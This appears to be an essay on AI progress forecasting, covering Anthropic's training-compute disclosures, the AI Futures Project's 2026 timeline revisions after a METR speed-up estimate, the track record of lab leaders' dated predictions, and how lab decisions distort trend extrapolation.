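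Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in that article. At about the same time, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that people often overestimate the compute used to train the company's models, according to 机器之心. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that Anthropic later clarified that this count includes reinforcement learning. A reply to that post suggests that the largest models, such as Mythos, may have used more.

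If a lab used less compute than outsiders thought, more of its progress must have come from better methods. Suppose an outsider attributes two years of progress to a 100-fold increase in compute and a tenfold increase in the efficiency of methods, for a total gain of 1,000-fold. If compute in fact grew only tenfold, methods must have become 100 times more efficient to produce the same gain. This changes the forecast if a shortage of chips stops compute from growing. Another 1,000-fold gain would then take six years if methods improve at the rate the outsider assumed, but three at the corrected rate.

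The correction also weakens forecasts that treat large training runs as a warning sign. Many of Anthropic's 2026 models may fall below California's legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

### The AI Futures Project's November update

The AI Futures Project had already shortened its forecasts once in 2026, using mostly public data. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of new benchmark results and how impressive he found Claude Opus 4.6. A lab with an automated coder would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's timelines had become only slightly shorter.

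After METR's report, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used an estimate that AI alone has raised Anthropic's pace of progress to about 1.7 times what it was. This assumes that Anthropic is progressing at 1.9 times its old pace and that AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

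They then reran their model and kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. In those futures, the median arrival date for a "superhuman AI researcher", able to replace a lab's best human researchers, was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the date moved later because the acceleration looked more gradual. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

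Everyone who wrote the update now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Kokotajlo had previously expected the superhuman researcher soonest, but even he gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, so his median is now at least a year earlier.

The February date deserves less confidence than the broader shift. The model gave the observed speed-up such a low probability that the model itself may be wrong, and the few simulations that match may do so for the wrong reasons. The authors looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion. If the true pace was nearer 1.3 times, which METR considered plausible, AI would have raised it to only about 1.24, and most of the case for such a large revision would disappear.

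The forecasts also assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, which is another private decision. Anthropic announced its training delay 20 days after the update.

### Whether insiders forecast better

Lab leaders see unreleased models, so they should know better than outsiders what AI will be able to do in the next few months. But their public predictions with specific dates have had mixed accuracy.

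| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Elon Musk of xAI, March 2024: AI will probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 | Wrong |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025: AI will write 90% of code within three to six months | Too early for the software industry, though Amodei said in October that it was true inside Anthropic |
| Anthropic, March 2025: AI matching Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027 | Not yet due |
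| Sam Altman, June 2025: 2026 will likely bring systems that can find novel insights | Right, at least in mathematics |

Amodei's prediction about code may have been reasonable for his own company, but he seems to have wrongly assumed that other companies would adopt AI as quickly.

Outsiders did better than Musk, since even AI Digest's fairly bullish respondents mostly expected human-level AI after 2025. Their timelines may still prove too long if Anthropic's prediction is right. In late 2025, The Information reported that Manifold traders gave even odds of AGI arriving before 2036. A year later, the AI Futures Project's forecasts were much closer to Anthropic's. But METR found in October 2026 that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model.

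Traders betting real money gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing AGI in 2026. Those odds are a poor guide to when AGI will arrive, because OpenAI decides what to call AGI and when to announce it.

Lab leaders have reasons to predict fast progress. Such predictions attract investors and staff, and a leader who worries about safety may want governments to act soon. Google's employees were too optimistic about their own projects even in an internal prediction market with small prizes. But a lab may also play down its progress to avoid regulation or conceal a lead. Anthropic's phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" made its acceleration look less certain than its own figures implied.

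Selective quotation makes the record harder to judge. Leaders give many interviews, so critics can pick out only the predictions that failed, and admirers only those that came true. The four predictions above are only well-known examples. Many predictions are also too vague to score. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) notes that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within about five years, and those predictions aren't due until around 2030. Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI to run another lab, has said that AI able to learn as well as a person is 5 to 20 years away.

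The disagreement suggests that secret information does not settle longer-range questions. Insiders clearly knew more about the pace of research in August 2026, but there is little evidence that they are better at forecasting what AI will do several years ahead.

The predictions in *AI 2027*, a scenario that drew partly on Kokotajlo's experience as an OpenAI employee, have been graded more systematically. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had come at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to about 75%. But by November 2026, they estimated that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario. *AI 2027* also gave 2027 as its authors' most likely year for AGI and said their median dates were later. Many readers missed this distinction.

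### How far long-run trends absorb these decisions

Some forecasters would reply that individual lab decisions don't matter much, because progress over many years follows fairly smooth trends. The arithmetic supports this for release dates. A four-month change in the gap between internal and public models distorts the apparent pace of progress by 33% over one year, but by only 7% over five. A delay at one lab also affects the best public score across all labs less than it affects that lab's own, because its closest rivals may release something similar within a few months.

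Trends are less reliable when several labs change direction together. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time labs turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. It found signs of acceleration in three of four measures. OpenAI had been working on such methods in secret, and the Q* leak of November 2023 was an early public hint. Someone extending the old trend would have missed the change, and their error would have grown every year.

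Using revenue, which Lifland and colleagues added to their methods in August, could avoid some of the problems with benchmarks. But Todd shows in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that revenue trends can mislead too. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share of their combined revenue rises, combined growth speeds up even if neither company grows faster.

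The reply therefore works best for forecasts at least five years ahead and for decisions about when to release a model. If a milestone is ten years away, a six-month error about the gap changes the remaining time by 5%. If it is one year away, as the AI Futures Project now expects for its superhuman researcher, the same error is half the remaining time. A decision that doubles the pace of research would halve the remaining time however far away the milestone is.
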